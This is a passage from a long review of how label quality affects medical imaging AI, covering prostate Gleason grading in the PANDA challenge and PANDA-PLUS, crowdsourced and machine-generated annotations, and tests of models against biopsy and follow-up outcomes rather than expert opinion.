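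A single experienced grader gives more consistent labels than a hospital's archive of reports. But if that person has an unusually low threshold for grading tissue as pattern 4 rather than 3, the same error appears on every borderline slide.

### The PANDA challenge

Both sets of labels were used in the Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment (PANDA) challenge, a public competition that Bulten, Kartasalo and Chen (2022) describe in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*. It gave 1,290 developers 10,616 biopsies to train on. Radboud supplied 5,160 of them, and *Label Distribution Learning for Automatic Cancer Grading of Histopathological Images* explains that trained students read the reports and assigned the labels. One specialist graded the other 5,456, which came from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. Within ten days of the start, one team's model reached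 a weighted kappa above 0.90 against specialist panels.

Several of the best teams regarded the labels as a main obstacle and used software to clean them. They trained a model, looked for slides where its prediction was far from the recorded grade, and removed or relabeled those slides. They then trained again, cleaning more aggressively as the model improved. This should remove isolated mistakes, such as a student's misreading of a report. It can't correct an error that most of the labels share, and it may make that error worse. If two thirds of the labels for some kind of gland are wrong, the model will learn the wrong answer, and the software will flag the correctly labeled slides as mistakes.

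Every team that reached the validation phase also averaged the predictions of several models, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models learned from the same labels.

After the competition, the organizers ran 15 teams' models on new biopsies. The models' average agreement with specialists (kappa) was 0.931 on biopsies from the two training centers, 0.862 on 741 American biopsies and 0.868 on 330 from Karolinska University Hospital. General pathologists graded some of the Dutch and American biopsies for comparison.

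| Biopsies | Models' weighted kappa | General pathologists' weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70 from the Netherlands | 0.876 | 0.765 (13 pathologists from eight countries) |
| 237 from the United States | 0.828 | 0.820 (20 US pathologists) |

The models clearly beat the pathologists on the Dutch biopsies and tied with them on the American ones. Part of the reason may be that the models had trained on slides from the same Dutch hospital. Another possible reason is that the American pathologists were scored against a panel of US and Canadian specialists, who probably shared their grading habits, while the 13 international pathologists who read the Dutch biopsies were scored against a Dutch panel. A difference in grading habits would have lowered the international pathologists' scores even if they were just as good at recognizing cancer.

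The organizers also compared how well a typical model and a typical pathologist detected cancer in the American biopsies. The model found 96.4% of the cancers and the pathologist 91.9%, but the model correctly cleared only 75% of the benign biopsies, compared with the pathologist's 95%. The specialists who set the reference standard could use immunohistochemistry, an additional stain that helps identify tumor, so the pathologists' misses are unlikely to be just differences of opinion. As with the retinal models, a lower threshold for calling cancer explains at least part of the model's higher sensitivity.

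### Whether the models exported their teachers' habits

In the PANDA paper, Bulten and colleagues warn that algorithms could learn the grading habits of particular pathologists. The Swedish external test was poorly suited to detecting this, because the specialist who alone set its reference standard had also graded the Swedish training slides. A model that had learned this person's habits would have scored higher. The organizers point out that the specialist agreed closely with other experts on the internal test biopsies, which limits how unusual those habits can be.

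The American test is more informative because nobody on its panel had labeled the training data. In that test, the models graded too high, placing many group 3 cancers in group 4, while the general pathologists tended to grade too low. Different grading conventions among the specialists can't explain much of these errors, because when the European experts graded American biopsies and the American experts graded European ones, each side's majority vote matched the other's reference standard with a kappa of about 0.94.

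The training labels could still have been higher than the panels' grades, because half of them came from routine reports. But the mix of cases may explain the overgrading equally well. Grade groups 4 and 5 made up 32% of the cancers in the training set but only 10% of those in the American set. A model trained on many high-grade cancers will lean toward high grades when a slide is ambiguous, even if every label was correct. The organizers attribute the overgrading to such differences between the datasets and to thresholds that the teams had chosen on European slides.

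A model can learn a hospital's grading habits only if something in the image reveals the hospital. Microscope slides contain many such clues, partly because laboratories use different scanners and stains. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites a study of ten large pathology models in which the features computed by nine of them identified the medical center with 93% to 99% accuracy. A network trained on PANDA could therefore learn to grade Dutch-looking slides in line with the Dutch reports and Swedish-looking slides in line with the Swedish specialist, instead of averaging the two. Its grades at a third hospital might then depend on whether that hospital's slides looked more like the Dutch or the Swedish ones.

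Pathology models also pick up features that identify individual slides. Ebbert and Della Corte cut nine PANDA slides from nine patients into patches and ran the patches through seven pathology models. Using the models' features, a simple classifier could tell which slide a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When a classifier learned Gleason patterns from part of a slide and graded the rest, it graded 72% to 80% of patches correctly. When it learned from eight slides and graded the ninth, accuracy fell to between 47% and 60%, while always answering "pattern 4" would have scored about 46%. With only nine slides and such a basic classifier, the experiment is little guide to how well a fully trained grading model would do, but it shows that a slide's overall look can strongly interfere with grading based on gland shape.

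The model that won PANDA has performed reasonably well elsewhere. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues (2023) ran it on biopsies from a German and an Austrian hospital that 10 or 11 pathologists had also graded. Its average kappa was 0.72 on the German biopsies and 0.69 on the Austrian ones, which was typical of the group. The individual pathologists' averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 on the German biopsies and from 0.64 to 0.76 on the Austrian ones. Tolkach and colleagues' own model scored slightly higher, at 0.77 and 0.72, but its training data included a few slides from the German hospital. Both comparisons measure agreement among readers, which, as in the CheXNet test, tends to favor a model that gives the most typical answer.

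### PANDA-PLUS and its lower grades

*PANDA-PLUS* (Hopson, Mildon and colleagues, December 2025) provides new annotations for 546 of the PANDA images. The new annotations classify each gland, while the original labels gave one grade for a whole slide. The new grades were consistently lower than the originals, and the disagreement was largest among the higher grades. Hopson and colleagues conclude that the original dataset may contain grading errors and recommend their annotations as a better alternative.

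Some of the change at the top of the scale would happen even if the two sets of graders were equally good. Group 5 is the highest grade, so the slides labeled group 5 include some overgraded cancers but no undergraded ones. Grading them again will lower their average. The same effect should raise grades at the bottom of the scale, so random error alone can't produce lower grades across the board.

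That leaves a systematic difference, and there are reasons to think the errors were in the original labels. Each label was typically one pathologist's overall impression of a slide, and half came from a student's reading of a report. Outlining every gland also makes it possible to measure each pattern's share rather than estimate it roughly. Hopson and colleagues show that coarser annotations can distort these proportions and change the grade.

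But the new annotations also depend largely on one person. Ebbert and Della Corte report that pre-medical undergraduates, trained in prostate anatomy and Gleason grading, marked the glands over about three years. Senior reviewers supervised them, and one pathologist with more than 30 years of experience did the final check. If that pathologist requires clearer fusion than others do before calling a gland pattern 4, or more disorder before calling an area pattern 5, grades will be lower throughout the dataset without anyone having made a mistake. The students' outlines may also have influenced the pathologist, who saw them before judging the slides.

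Under the rule for small areas, disagreement over a few glands could have a larger effect on the grade when one of the possible patterns is pattern 5. In the biopsy from the earlier table with 60% pattern 3, 35% pattern 4 and 5% pattern 5, the small area of pattern 5 raises the grade from group 2 to group 4. A reader who considers that area poorly cut pattern 4, or too small to count, lowers the grade by two groups.

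If the original high grades had been far too high by most specialists' standards, the PANDA models trained on them should have disagreed badly with the specialist panels. Instead, they reached a weighted kappa of 0.931 on biopsies from the same two centers. However, weighted kappa gives only a small penalty for differences of one group, and the models did grade too high in the American test. Most likely, the original labels were somewhat high and the PANDA-PLUS pathologist grades lower than many colleagues would. Several specialists from other hospitals could grade the disputed slides, without seeing either label, to show how much each contributed.

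Models trained on the original labels will have learned any systematic difference between those labels and the PANDA-PLUS annotations. Such a model would assign group 4 or 5 to some men whom the PANDA-PLUS pathologist would place in group 3. Retraining on the new annotations would lower those grades, but it might only replace one pathologist's boundary with another's. Researchers would have to compare how well the grades predict patient outcomes to find out which boundary is better, and the PANDA study did not link its grades to outcomes.

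### Predicting recurrence and death

Pathologists grade prostate cancer to predict how dangerous it is, so grades can be checked against patient outcomes, which don't depend on any grading convention. Studies usually report the c-index, a version of the AUC for follow-up data. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one whose cancer returned or killed him sooner had the higher predicted risk.

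Nagpal and colleagues had follow-up data for 320 of their 331 patients. They calculated the c-index for recurrence or progression twice, first from the grade groups and then from the estimated percentages of each Gleason pattern.

| Who graded | C-index from grade groups | C-index from pattern percentages |
|---|---|---|
| General pathologists | 0.63 | 0.674 |
| Model | 0.65 | 0.697 |
| Specialists | 0.69 | 0.690 |

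With grade groups, the specialists' grades predicted outcomes best, and the model was only slightly ahead of the general pathologists. The specialists' result supports using them as the reference standard. Using percentages instead of grade groups improved the predictions of both the model and the general pathologists by more than the difference between them. Much of a model's advantage may therefore come from measuring areas, and five broad groups discard most of that information. The differences are small for 320 patients, and the researchers called them a trend. In their reply to critics, Nagpal and colleagues added that treatment after surgery, on which they had no data, could have distorted the comparison.

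A larger study found a clearer advantage. In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021) trained a new network on the same 112 million patches and applied it to prostates surgically removed in Graz, Austria. Among the 1,517 patients whose original reports included a Gleason score, the model's c-index for death from prostate cancer was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the reported grades. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was wide, from 0.01 to 0.15, because only 53 of these men had died of the disease.

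Pathologists had put 436 of the patients in groups 3 to 5. The model placed 181 of those men in its two lowest risk groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer. If other hospitals found the same, some men could avoid radiation or hormone treatment after surgery.

This is some of the best evidence that a model trained on pathologists' labels can outperform pathologists' grades on a standard that pathologists didn't set. But the comparison favored the model in two ways. First, Wulczyn and colleagues converted its pattern percentages into a risk score by fitting them to deaths among the Graz patients, leaving out one patient at a time, and made no such adjustment to the pathologists' grades. They report similar results when they converted the percentages directly into grade groups, so the fitting probably doesn't fully explain the model's advantage. Second, the pathologists' grades came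 from reports dated 2000 to 2014, and pathologists revised the Gleason system substantially in 2005 and 2014. Some of the grades followed older rules, so specialists grading the same slides today might do better.

Other researchers have stopped training models on Gleason labels. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a four-group grading system developed with AI using data from 2,647 surgical patients with at least ten years of follow-up. The paper reports that this system predicted outcomes better than the five grade groups.

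Westhaeusser and colleagues argue that a model trained on human grades repeats human errors, so they trained their model, PCAI, on whether the cancer came back. They tested it on biopsies from two Swedish hospitals. In 269 patients from Malmö, PCAI's c-index was 0.864, against 0.817 for the grades from routine diagnosis. In 123 patients from Uppsala, the two were nearly equal, at 0.604 for PCAI and 0.597 for the grades. Eight of the researchers work part time for a company that develops pathology software.

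Three pathologists also regraded the Malmö biopsies for the study, with c-indices of 0.838, 0.834 and 0.641. The paper emphasizes PCAI's 9-point lead over their average, but most of that lead comes from the third pathologist's low score. PCAI led each of the other two by about 3 points.

PCAI also beat the five grade groups by 3 points on small tissue samples from 826 surgical patients in Hamburg. For these samples, pathologists had recorded the percentage of each Gleason pattern and combined the percentages into a continuous score. The c-index of that score was within 0.1 points of PCAI's, so PCAI, which was trained on thousands of patients' outcomes, predicted recurrence no better than the pathologists' continuous score.

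## Students, crowds and games: training medical imaging models on non-expert annotations

The students who read reports for PANDA and marked glands for PANDA-PLUS saved pathologists a lot of work. Other projects let almost anyone label medical images, and rely on multiple answers per image and quality checks to make up for the annotators' lack of training. Such a project can show that the crowd's pooled answer matches an expert's, or that a model trained on the crowd's labels is more accurate than the people who supplied them. Of the projects below, only one, on blood cells, compared a model's accuracy with its annotators'.

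### A game with lung ultrasound clips

DiagnosUs is a phone app on which people compete to label medical images for small cash prizes. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used it to label 2,384 short clips from 203 emergency patients. Players judged whether each clip showed no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged ones. B-lines are bright streaks that run from the lung's surface to the bottom of the picture and indicate congestion. In less than six days, 426 people gave 99,238 answers, and the prizes totaled $1,100.

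The app controlled quality in five steps:

1. Six experts labeled 195 training clips in advance. A player who answered one of these immediately saw the experts' answer. There was also an optional tutorial.
2. The app mixed the training clips with others in random order, so players didn't know which answers would count toward their score. The others included 198 test clips, which the experts had also labeled but whose answers players never saw.
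3. Each player had a running score, the share of correct answers on the last 50 clips with a known label. The app discarded an answer if the player's score at that moment was below 80%, or if the player had answered fewer than 25 such clips.
4. Voting on a new clip ended when the leading answer was three votes ahead, or after 15 votes.
5. The winning answer became the clip's label, and the app then used the clip to teach and score other players.

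The score filter removed about two thirds of the answers, and only 114 players contributed to the final labels. Another DiagnosUs project, *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, made the training compulsory. Players outlined the affected skin in eight practice photographs and, after each one, saw a dermatologist's outline and their own accuracy score.

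The three-vote rule saves a lot of effort on easy clips. Suppose there are two possible answers and each player is independently right 80% of the time. Ignoring the 15-vote limit, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes with probability

1 ÷ [1 + (0.2 ÷ 0.8)³] = 98.5%

and this takes about five votes on average. If only 30% of players recognize the finding, as on the hard images in the 90/10 example, the probability is 1 ÷ [1 + (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³], or 7%. Voting still ends after six or seven votes, usually with the wrong answer, and the clip then teaches that answer to other players.

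The crowd's labels matched the experts' majority vote on 87.9% of the test clips. The six experts individually matched it on 85.0% on average, and two of them did better than the crowd. The difference between the crowd and the expert average could be due to chance. But each expert's vote also counted toward that majority. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8% and the crowd's was 87.4%.

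This result came from the clips without B-lines, which made up 70% of the test. The crowd got 99.3% of them right, compared with 91.5% for the experts. On clips with separate B-lines, the subtlest of the three categories, the crowd was right 50% of the time and the experts 64%. There were only 36 such clips, so this gap could be due to chance. When at least 80% of the votes on a clip agreed, the crowd matched the experts 96% of the time, so a project could accept those labels and send the rest to experts. Duggan and colleagues did not train a model on the labels.

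Outlining B-lines on still images went better. In *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation*, Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023) collected 21,154 annotations from 214 people in two and a half days. The crowd's pooled answers were closer to the reference than individual experts' answers in both the location and the number of lines. For the number of lines, the mean squared error was 0.239 for the crowd and 0.308 for individual experts.

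### Dividing cells and a misleading quiz

Pathologists count dividing cells to grade breast cancer. In *AggNet* (Albarqouni, Baur and colleagues, 2016), the annotators were workers on CrowdFlower, a site for small paid tasks. According to the paper's reprint in Albarqouni's thesis, *Machine Learning for Biomedical Applications* (2017), a network trained on pathologists' labels first picked out possible dividing cells. Workers read short instructions with good and bad examples, took a quiz without being told it was one, and then judged the network's candidates in batches of five. A few more test items with known answers were hidden among the candidates.

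At least ten workers judged each of 550 candidates. An extra layer in the network jointly estimated the true labels and each worker's sensitivity and specificity, using a version of Raykar and colleagues' method. The network then retrained on the estimated labels.

On 22 images from three patients, the retrained network had an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.808 after retraining on the crowd's majority vote and 0.843 after retraining on the correct labels. Retraining on the correct labels gave a slightly higher F1 (0.625 against 0.613). It would be surprising if crowd labels were better than correct ones, and three patients are too few to show it.

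In a larger test, on 295 images from another 11 patients, training on the crowd's labels made the network worse. Its F1 was 0.303 after training on expert labels. Further training on the crowd's labels lowered it to 0.267 when the workers were carefully weighted, and to 0.004 when the labels were decided by majority vote.

The quiz didn't help either. Dropping workers who scored below 70% on it made the pooled labels less accurate, and so did giving extra weight to those with high scores. Some workers did well on the quiz and then gave answers that carried almost no information. Albarqouni suspects the quiz items were too ambiguous. A running score like the one on DiagnosUs at least shows when a player stops trying, but it also depends on test items with clear answers.

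The researchers also tried to train a network on crowd labels alone, but it quickly memorized the few hundred examples. When they asked workers to mark dividing cells in whole images instead of judging candidates, each worker marked only a few cells and skipped most of the difficult ones.

### Two data scientists and 4,700 chest X-rays

Two people with a background in data science and no medical training annotated chest drains in ChestX-ray14 for *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023). After studying annotation guides, they independently rated 3,709 images on a five-step scale from "certainly no drain" to "certainly a drain". The pooled set includes only the 3,543 images about which both annotators were certain.

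They also labeled four kinds of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, another public collection. Their labels agreed almost perfectly with PadChest's own (a kappa of 0.91) for tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck. Agreement was good for chest drains (0.72) and moderate for the tubes that run through the nose to the stomach or through the mouth to the windpipe. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in PadChest's labels, about 90% of which software had extracted from reports.

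A network trained on the drain labels had an AUC of 0.92 on test images labeled by the annotators and 0.90 on images that a radiologist had labeled separately. It had therefore learned to detect drains, not just to reproduce the two annotators' habits. The study doesn't compare the network with either annotator on the radiologist's images, so it can't show which was better. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend using non-expert labels only for training, and warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

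### Blood cells: a model that beat its annotators

In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), the task was to decide whether a white blood cell in an image was a blast, a type of cell that doctors look for when diagnosing leukemia. Three specialists in blood pathology judged the images independently, and the study used only the 549 on which all three agreed, with their shared judgment as the reference standard.

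The first group of annotators was 360 Mechanical Turk workers with no special training. They looked at 16 screens of labeled examples, practiced on 24 cells with feedback, and then judged 120 cells without feedback. The second group consisted of 175 users of the DiagnosUs app. Of the 75 who gave an occupation, 32 were medical students and 22 had or were getting some other training in health care. A third of the cells they saw had a known answer, which the app showed them afterwards.

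Epping and colleagues trained a network on the pooled labels and scored both the labels and the network on the same held-out images.

| Annotators | Judgments per image | Average individual | Pooled labels | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 5 | 65% | 73.5% | 81.1% |
| Mechanical Turk | All (about 74) | 65% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| DiagnosUs, yes or no | 5 | 70% | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| DiagnosUs, yes or no | All (about 62) | 70% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
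| DiagnosUs, recalibrated | 5 | 68% | 83.9% | 89.5% |
| DiagnosUs, recalibrated | All (about 52) | 68% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

In every row, the model was far more accurate than the average annotator. In all but the last, it was also more accurate than the pooled labels it had learned from. The study doesn't compare the model with the best individual annotators.

The model's lead over its labels shrinks as the number of judgments per image grows, because voting removes random errors that the network would otherwise average out. Five judgments leave many of these errors in the labels. With 50 or more, voting removes most of them, and the errors that remain are mostly ones the annotators share.

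DiagnosUs users shared a bias toward labeling cells as blasts. When the researchers averaged all the probabilities users gave, the crowd identified all 150 blasts but also labeled 35 of 150 other cells as blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest that people with medical training would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer. A network trained on these labels was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the labels themselves, so it had learned nearly all of the bias.

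### Recalibrating each annotator

The bottom two rows of the table show what happens when the researchers correct the bias before pooling. They used each person's answers on cells with known labels to fit two numbers, α and β, and then converted that person's other answers with

ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = α ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

where p is the probability of a blast that the person gave and f is the corrected one. An α below 1 pulls an overconfident person's answers toward 50%. A negative β lowers the answers of someone who says "blast" too readily.

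Suppose three people judge a cell that is not a blast.

| Annotator | Answer | α | β | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well calibrated | 20% | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| B, overconfident | 95% | 0.25 | 0 | 68% |
| C, leans toward "blast" | 70% | 1 | −1 | 46% |
| Average | 62% | | | 45% |

Both a majority vote and the average of the original answers give "blast". The average of the corrected answers gives "not a blast". B still thinks the cell is a blast, but now has less influence on the result.

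On DiagnosUs, recalibration cut the number of non-blast cells mislabeled as blasts from 35 to 9, but it also led to one missed blast. It hardly changed the accuracy of individual annotators. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, six known answers per person gave almost the full benefit.

Dawid-Skene estimation could not have found this bias as reliably, because most of the annotators leaned the same way. A few correct answers show the direction of the lean, but the method that uses them assumes that an annotator's bias is similar across images. A single α and β per person can't correct the error if nearly everyone misses one unusual kind of blast.

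The results may be better than a hospital would get, because the study left out cells that the specialists disagreed on, and about half of the remaining cells were blasts.

### Which tasks suit non-experts

A common view is that non-experts can recognize shapes, count and draw outlines, but tend to make the same mistakes as each other when a finding requires clinical knowledge. Some evidence supports this view. *Applications of crowdsourcing in health* describes BioGames, an older project in which game players identified malaria-infected red blood cells with 99% accuracy. Non-experts also did well at outlining B-lines and spotting tracheostomy tubes. Even these tasks usually need several people per image. In *Crowdsourced human-based computational approach for tagging peripheral blood smear sample images* (2025), a study of sickle cell disease, individual Mechanical Turk workers had an F-measure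 of 0.78, while automated methods scored about 0.94. The workers came close to those methods only on images where they strongly agreed.

Crowds did poorly on dividing cells and separate B-lines, even though both are visible shapes. Yet the recalibrated crowd got 96.7% right when identifying blasts, which sounds like a specialist's job. Performance seems to depend more on how closely the target resembles other things in the image and whether annotators can practice on examples with clear answers. The retinal crowds that mistook so many healthy retinas for diseased ones had seen only a few examples.

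None of these projects asked non-experts to diagnose something like pneumonia, so they mostly don't test the claim that non-experts fail at such tasks. Experts have trouble with pneumonia too. Cheplygina and colleagues compared several sets of labels, most of them from experts, for the same ChestX-ray14 images and found almost no agreement on it. Combining annotators' votes can't supply the patient's symptoms, which are missing from the images.

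One solution is to give non-experts an easier task. In *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels*, Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated annotators who could tell tools, organs and other tissue apart in images of gallbladder surgery but couldn't name them. Adding three of these to a medically trained annotator improved a model's outlines by up to 6.9%, while adding a second medically trained annotator improved them by up to 9.3%. The simulated annotators never made mistakes, so real ones would probably help less.

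A "crowd" can also include many people with medical training. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, another DiagnosUs project, 38% of the 190 users who described themselves were medical students and 12% were physicians. Most said they used the app to improve their skills. Results from such a group may not apply to a general crowd working for pay.

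### Vision-language models as cheap annotators

A model that connects images with text can label a whole collection for almost nothing. The user writes a description of each class, such as "malignant" and "benign", and the model picks the one that best matches each image. It makes many mistakes, as a crowd worker does, but all the labels come from one annotator instead of many, so the same mistake is repeated on every image of the same kind.

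*Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* (2025) found that models for classifying tissue slides could tolerate about 10% wrong labels before their performance dropped. But the share of wrong labels isn't the only thing that matters, as Xu, James and Ryu (2026) showed in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They used BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model for biomedical images, to label patches of lymph node tissue as containing breast cancer or not. It mislabeled 27.2% of them. They then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping 27.2% of the correct labels.

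A network trained on ten correct labels and 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels reached an AUC of 0.844. With 50,000 randomly flipped labels in place of BiomedCLIP's, it reached 0.946, more than the 0.936 from training on 1,000 correct labels alone, because the random errors canceled. BiomedCLIP's errors did not cancel, and there was almost no weak-to-strong generalization. Its own AUC was 0.84, and networks that learned mainly from its labels reached between 0.841 and 0.865, although the largest had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest.

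On ChestX-ray14, the result reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels were slightly better than randomly flipped ones. Most findings in that collection are rare. If 2 of 100 X-rays show a finding, flipping 28% of the labels leaves one or two true positives among about 27 false ones. BiomedCLIP could only tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, but that still gives some information about each finding.

### When machine labels start to do harm

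Xu and colleagues then asked how many expert labels it takes before adding machine labels makes a model worse. Machine labels help when there are few expert labels, because the model has too little data to perform well. Once the model has enough expert labels to outperform the machine that supplies the extra ones, adding machine labels makes it worse. The table gives AUCs for expert labels alone and after adding machine labels (50,000 for the tissue patches, 5,000 for the others).

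| Collection | Machine labels start to do harm at | With few expert labels | With many expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (lymph node tissue) | About 100 expert labels | 10 labels: 0.579 → 0.846 | 5,000 labels: 0.970 → 0.874 |
| ISIC 2019 (eight kinds of skin lesion) | 20–50 | 20 labels: 0.568 → 0.602 | 500 labels: 0.812 → 0.672 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 250–500 | 50 labels: 0.532 → 0.622 | 5,000 labels: 0.746 → 0.671 |

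The harm grows with the number of machine labels. For a model with 5,000 expert labels on PatchCamelyon, adding 1,000 machine labels lowered AUC by 0.016, and adding 50,000 lowered it by 0.096. Training methods designed for noisy labels reduced the harm on ISIC 2019 but did not remove it.

Xu and colleagues propose adding machine labels to expert labels only if a model trained almost entirely on machine labels has a higher AUC than one trained on the expert labels alone, with both scored on the same small set of expert-labeled images. The rule's prediction of whether machine labels would help was correct in 39 of 42 settings on ISIC 2019 and ChestX-ray14, including all 30 where the effect was statistically significant.

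That record slightly overstates how well the rule works. With the fewest expert labels, the rule can compare the same two models whose difference it is supposed to predict. It is also unreliable when the two scores are close. In a separate test of how to word the descriptions, the rule narrowly favored a set of machine labels that then lowered the AUC by 0.054.

The thresholds in the table can also shift. In the same test, machine labels from three of the four wordings still helped at 100 expert labels on ISIC 2019, well past the threshold of 20 to 50. The model trained on expert labels alone was much weaker there than in the main experiment (about 0.53 against 0.656), so it had more to gain. A more accurate labeler than BiomedCLIP should also raise the threshold. The "expert" labels for ChestX-ray14 are the collection's own labels, which were mined from reports, so the threshold in that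 row is the point at which machine labels stop helping a model reproduce those mined labels.

Machine labels can improve a model's average performance across findings while making it worse at some of them. On ChestX-ray14, adding machine labels to 50 expert labels raised the average AUC by 0.09 but made the model worse at recognizing normal X-rays. The researchers had copied BiomedCLIP's score for "abnormal" to all 15 labels, including "no finding", for which it meant the opposite. The machine labels for pneumonia still helped when there were 5,000 expert labels.

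## Cancer confirmed by biopsy and follow-up: testing models against outcomes instead of opinions

Suppose a panel of radiologists and a model read the same 100 chest X-rays. The panel finds tumors in 15 of them, and the model marks the same 15 and three more. If the panel's opinion is the reference standard, the panel scores 100% and the model has three false alarms. CT scans of all the patients then show 20 tumors, including all 18 the model marked. By this standard, the model found 18 of the 20 and the panel found 15.

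The CT scans can show that the model did better because they test the panel as well. Biopsies and follow-up have the same advantage.

### Training labels and test standards

A model that predicts biopsy results more accurately than radiologists hasn't necessarily outperformed the people who labeled its training data. Its developers may have trained it on biopsy results too, in which case it didn't have to overcome mistaken readings in its training labels.

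| | Tested against readers' opinions | Tested against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on readers' labels | Measures how closely the model reproduces expert opinion | Can show that the model surpassed its labelers |
| Trained on outcomes | Counts disease that readers missed as the model's false alarms | Can show that the model surpassed human readers, but they weren't its labelers |

The panel-judged studies of retinal photographs and chest X-rays trained and tested their models on readers' opinions. Few studies train a model on readers' labels and then test it against outcomes. Wulczyn and colleagues did so with the Gleason model, which predicted deaths from prostate cancer better than the grades pathologists reported.

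Training on outcomes helps most with errors that most readers share. In the 90/10 example, most readers get the hard tenth of the images wrong, and so does a model trained on their labels. A model trained on biopsy results can get those images right if the disease leaves any visible trace. An outcome-trained model beating radiologists is therefore less surprising than a label-trained model doing so.

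### Chest X-rays checked against CT

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*, trained a network to distinguish normal chest X-rays from those showing lung cancer, tuberculosis, pneumonia or pneumothorax. They began with 57,481 X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal and 41,140 from patients with a confirmed disease. At least one of 15 radiologists reviewed each image. The reviewers removed 3,260 "normal" X-rays that showed a significant abnormality and 5,527 "abnormal" ones on which they saw nothing wrong. They also marked where the disease was on about a third of the remaining abnormal images.

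An "abnormal" label therefore meant that the patient had the disease and that a radiologist could see it. Outcomes and readers both shaped the training labels, so the study falls between the two rows of the table. The reviewers were confirming a known diagnosis, which makes a faint tumor easier to find. The physicians in the later comparison didn't know the diagnosis, so beating them doesn't show that the network improved on its labels.

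Removing the 5,527 images was probably better than relabeling them as normal, which would have taught the network that those patients were healthy. But it also kept the network from learning signs of disease that the reviewers couldn't see.

The test images came from 1,015 other patients in Korea and France. CT scans confirmed whether each patient was healthy or ill, except for those with pneumothorax, which doctors usually diagnose from the X-ray itself. Fifteen physicians read one of the five test sets, about 200 X-rays, first without the algorithm's output and then with it.

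| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC with the algorithm's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who were not radiologists | 0.814 | 69.9% | 90.1% | 0.904 |
| Radiologists | 0.896 | 81.2% | 94.8% | 0.939 |
| Chest radiologists | 0.932 | 87.6% | 94.6% | 0.958 |
| Algorithm, sensitive threshold | 0.983 | 91.3% | 100% | |
| Algorithm, strict threshold | 0.983 | 84.5% | 100% | |

The algorithm's AUC was significantly higher than that of 14 of the 15 physicians. The scoring may have widened the gap. The algorithm gave every image its own score, but physicians gave a confidence score only to the lesions they marked, so an image with a missed lesion ranked no higher than a healthy one. But even at a single threshold, the sensitive setting, the algorithm had higher sensitivity and specificity than the chest radiologists.

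In one patient, all 15 physicians missed a faint patch of pneumonia that was visible on CT. The algorithm marked the right place with a score of 0.371. If these physicians had been the reference panel, that mark would have counted as a false alarm. The algorithm would also have missed the case at its strict threshold of 0.46.

The comparison favored the algorithm in other ways. Every test image was either normal or showed one of the four diseases the algorithm had trained on, while the physicians were looking for any abnormality that needed attention. About half of the images were abnormal, far more than in most routine work. The physicians' test set also came from the hospital that had supplied the training images. At the high-sensitivity threshold, the algorithm's specificity was 100% at that hospital but only 63% at another Korean hospital and 57% in France. Its AUC was at least 0.973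 at every hospital, so it still ranked the images well, but the threshold that suited the first hospital produced many false alarms at the other two.

All three groups of physicians improved with the algorithm's help, but none reached its score. Some of their improvement may have come from looking at the same images a second time.

### Mammograms and lung scans

Researchers at Google published two studies of models that learned mainly from outcomes and were tested against them. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) counted a mammogram as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months in the UK or 27 months in the US. It compared the model's decisions with those radiologists had originally made for 25,856 British and 3,097 American women.

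In the US, the model's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and its false-negative rate 9.4 points lower. In the UK, where two people read each mammogram, its false-positive rate was 1.2 points lower than the first reader's and its false-negative rate 2.7 points lower. It was no worse than the second reader or the pair's final decision, but the study didn't show that it was better. In a separate test, six radiologists read 500 of the American cases, and the model's AUC was 0.115 higher than their average.

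The UK comparison is probably the best guide to routine screening, because the British women were representative of the program while the American set contained extra cancers. *ESR Essentials* (2025), the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, describes a similar contrast in other studies. AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists, in studies where the radiologists read cases for research. AI and radiologists performed similarly when researchers used the original decisions for women screened consecutively. One possible reason is that readers in a research study often see far more cancers than usual.

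Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in *Nature* later in 2020 that McKinney and colleagues had not published their code or described their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Independent researchers therefore could not test the model on their own patients.

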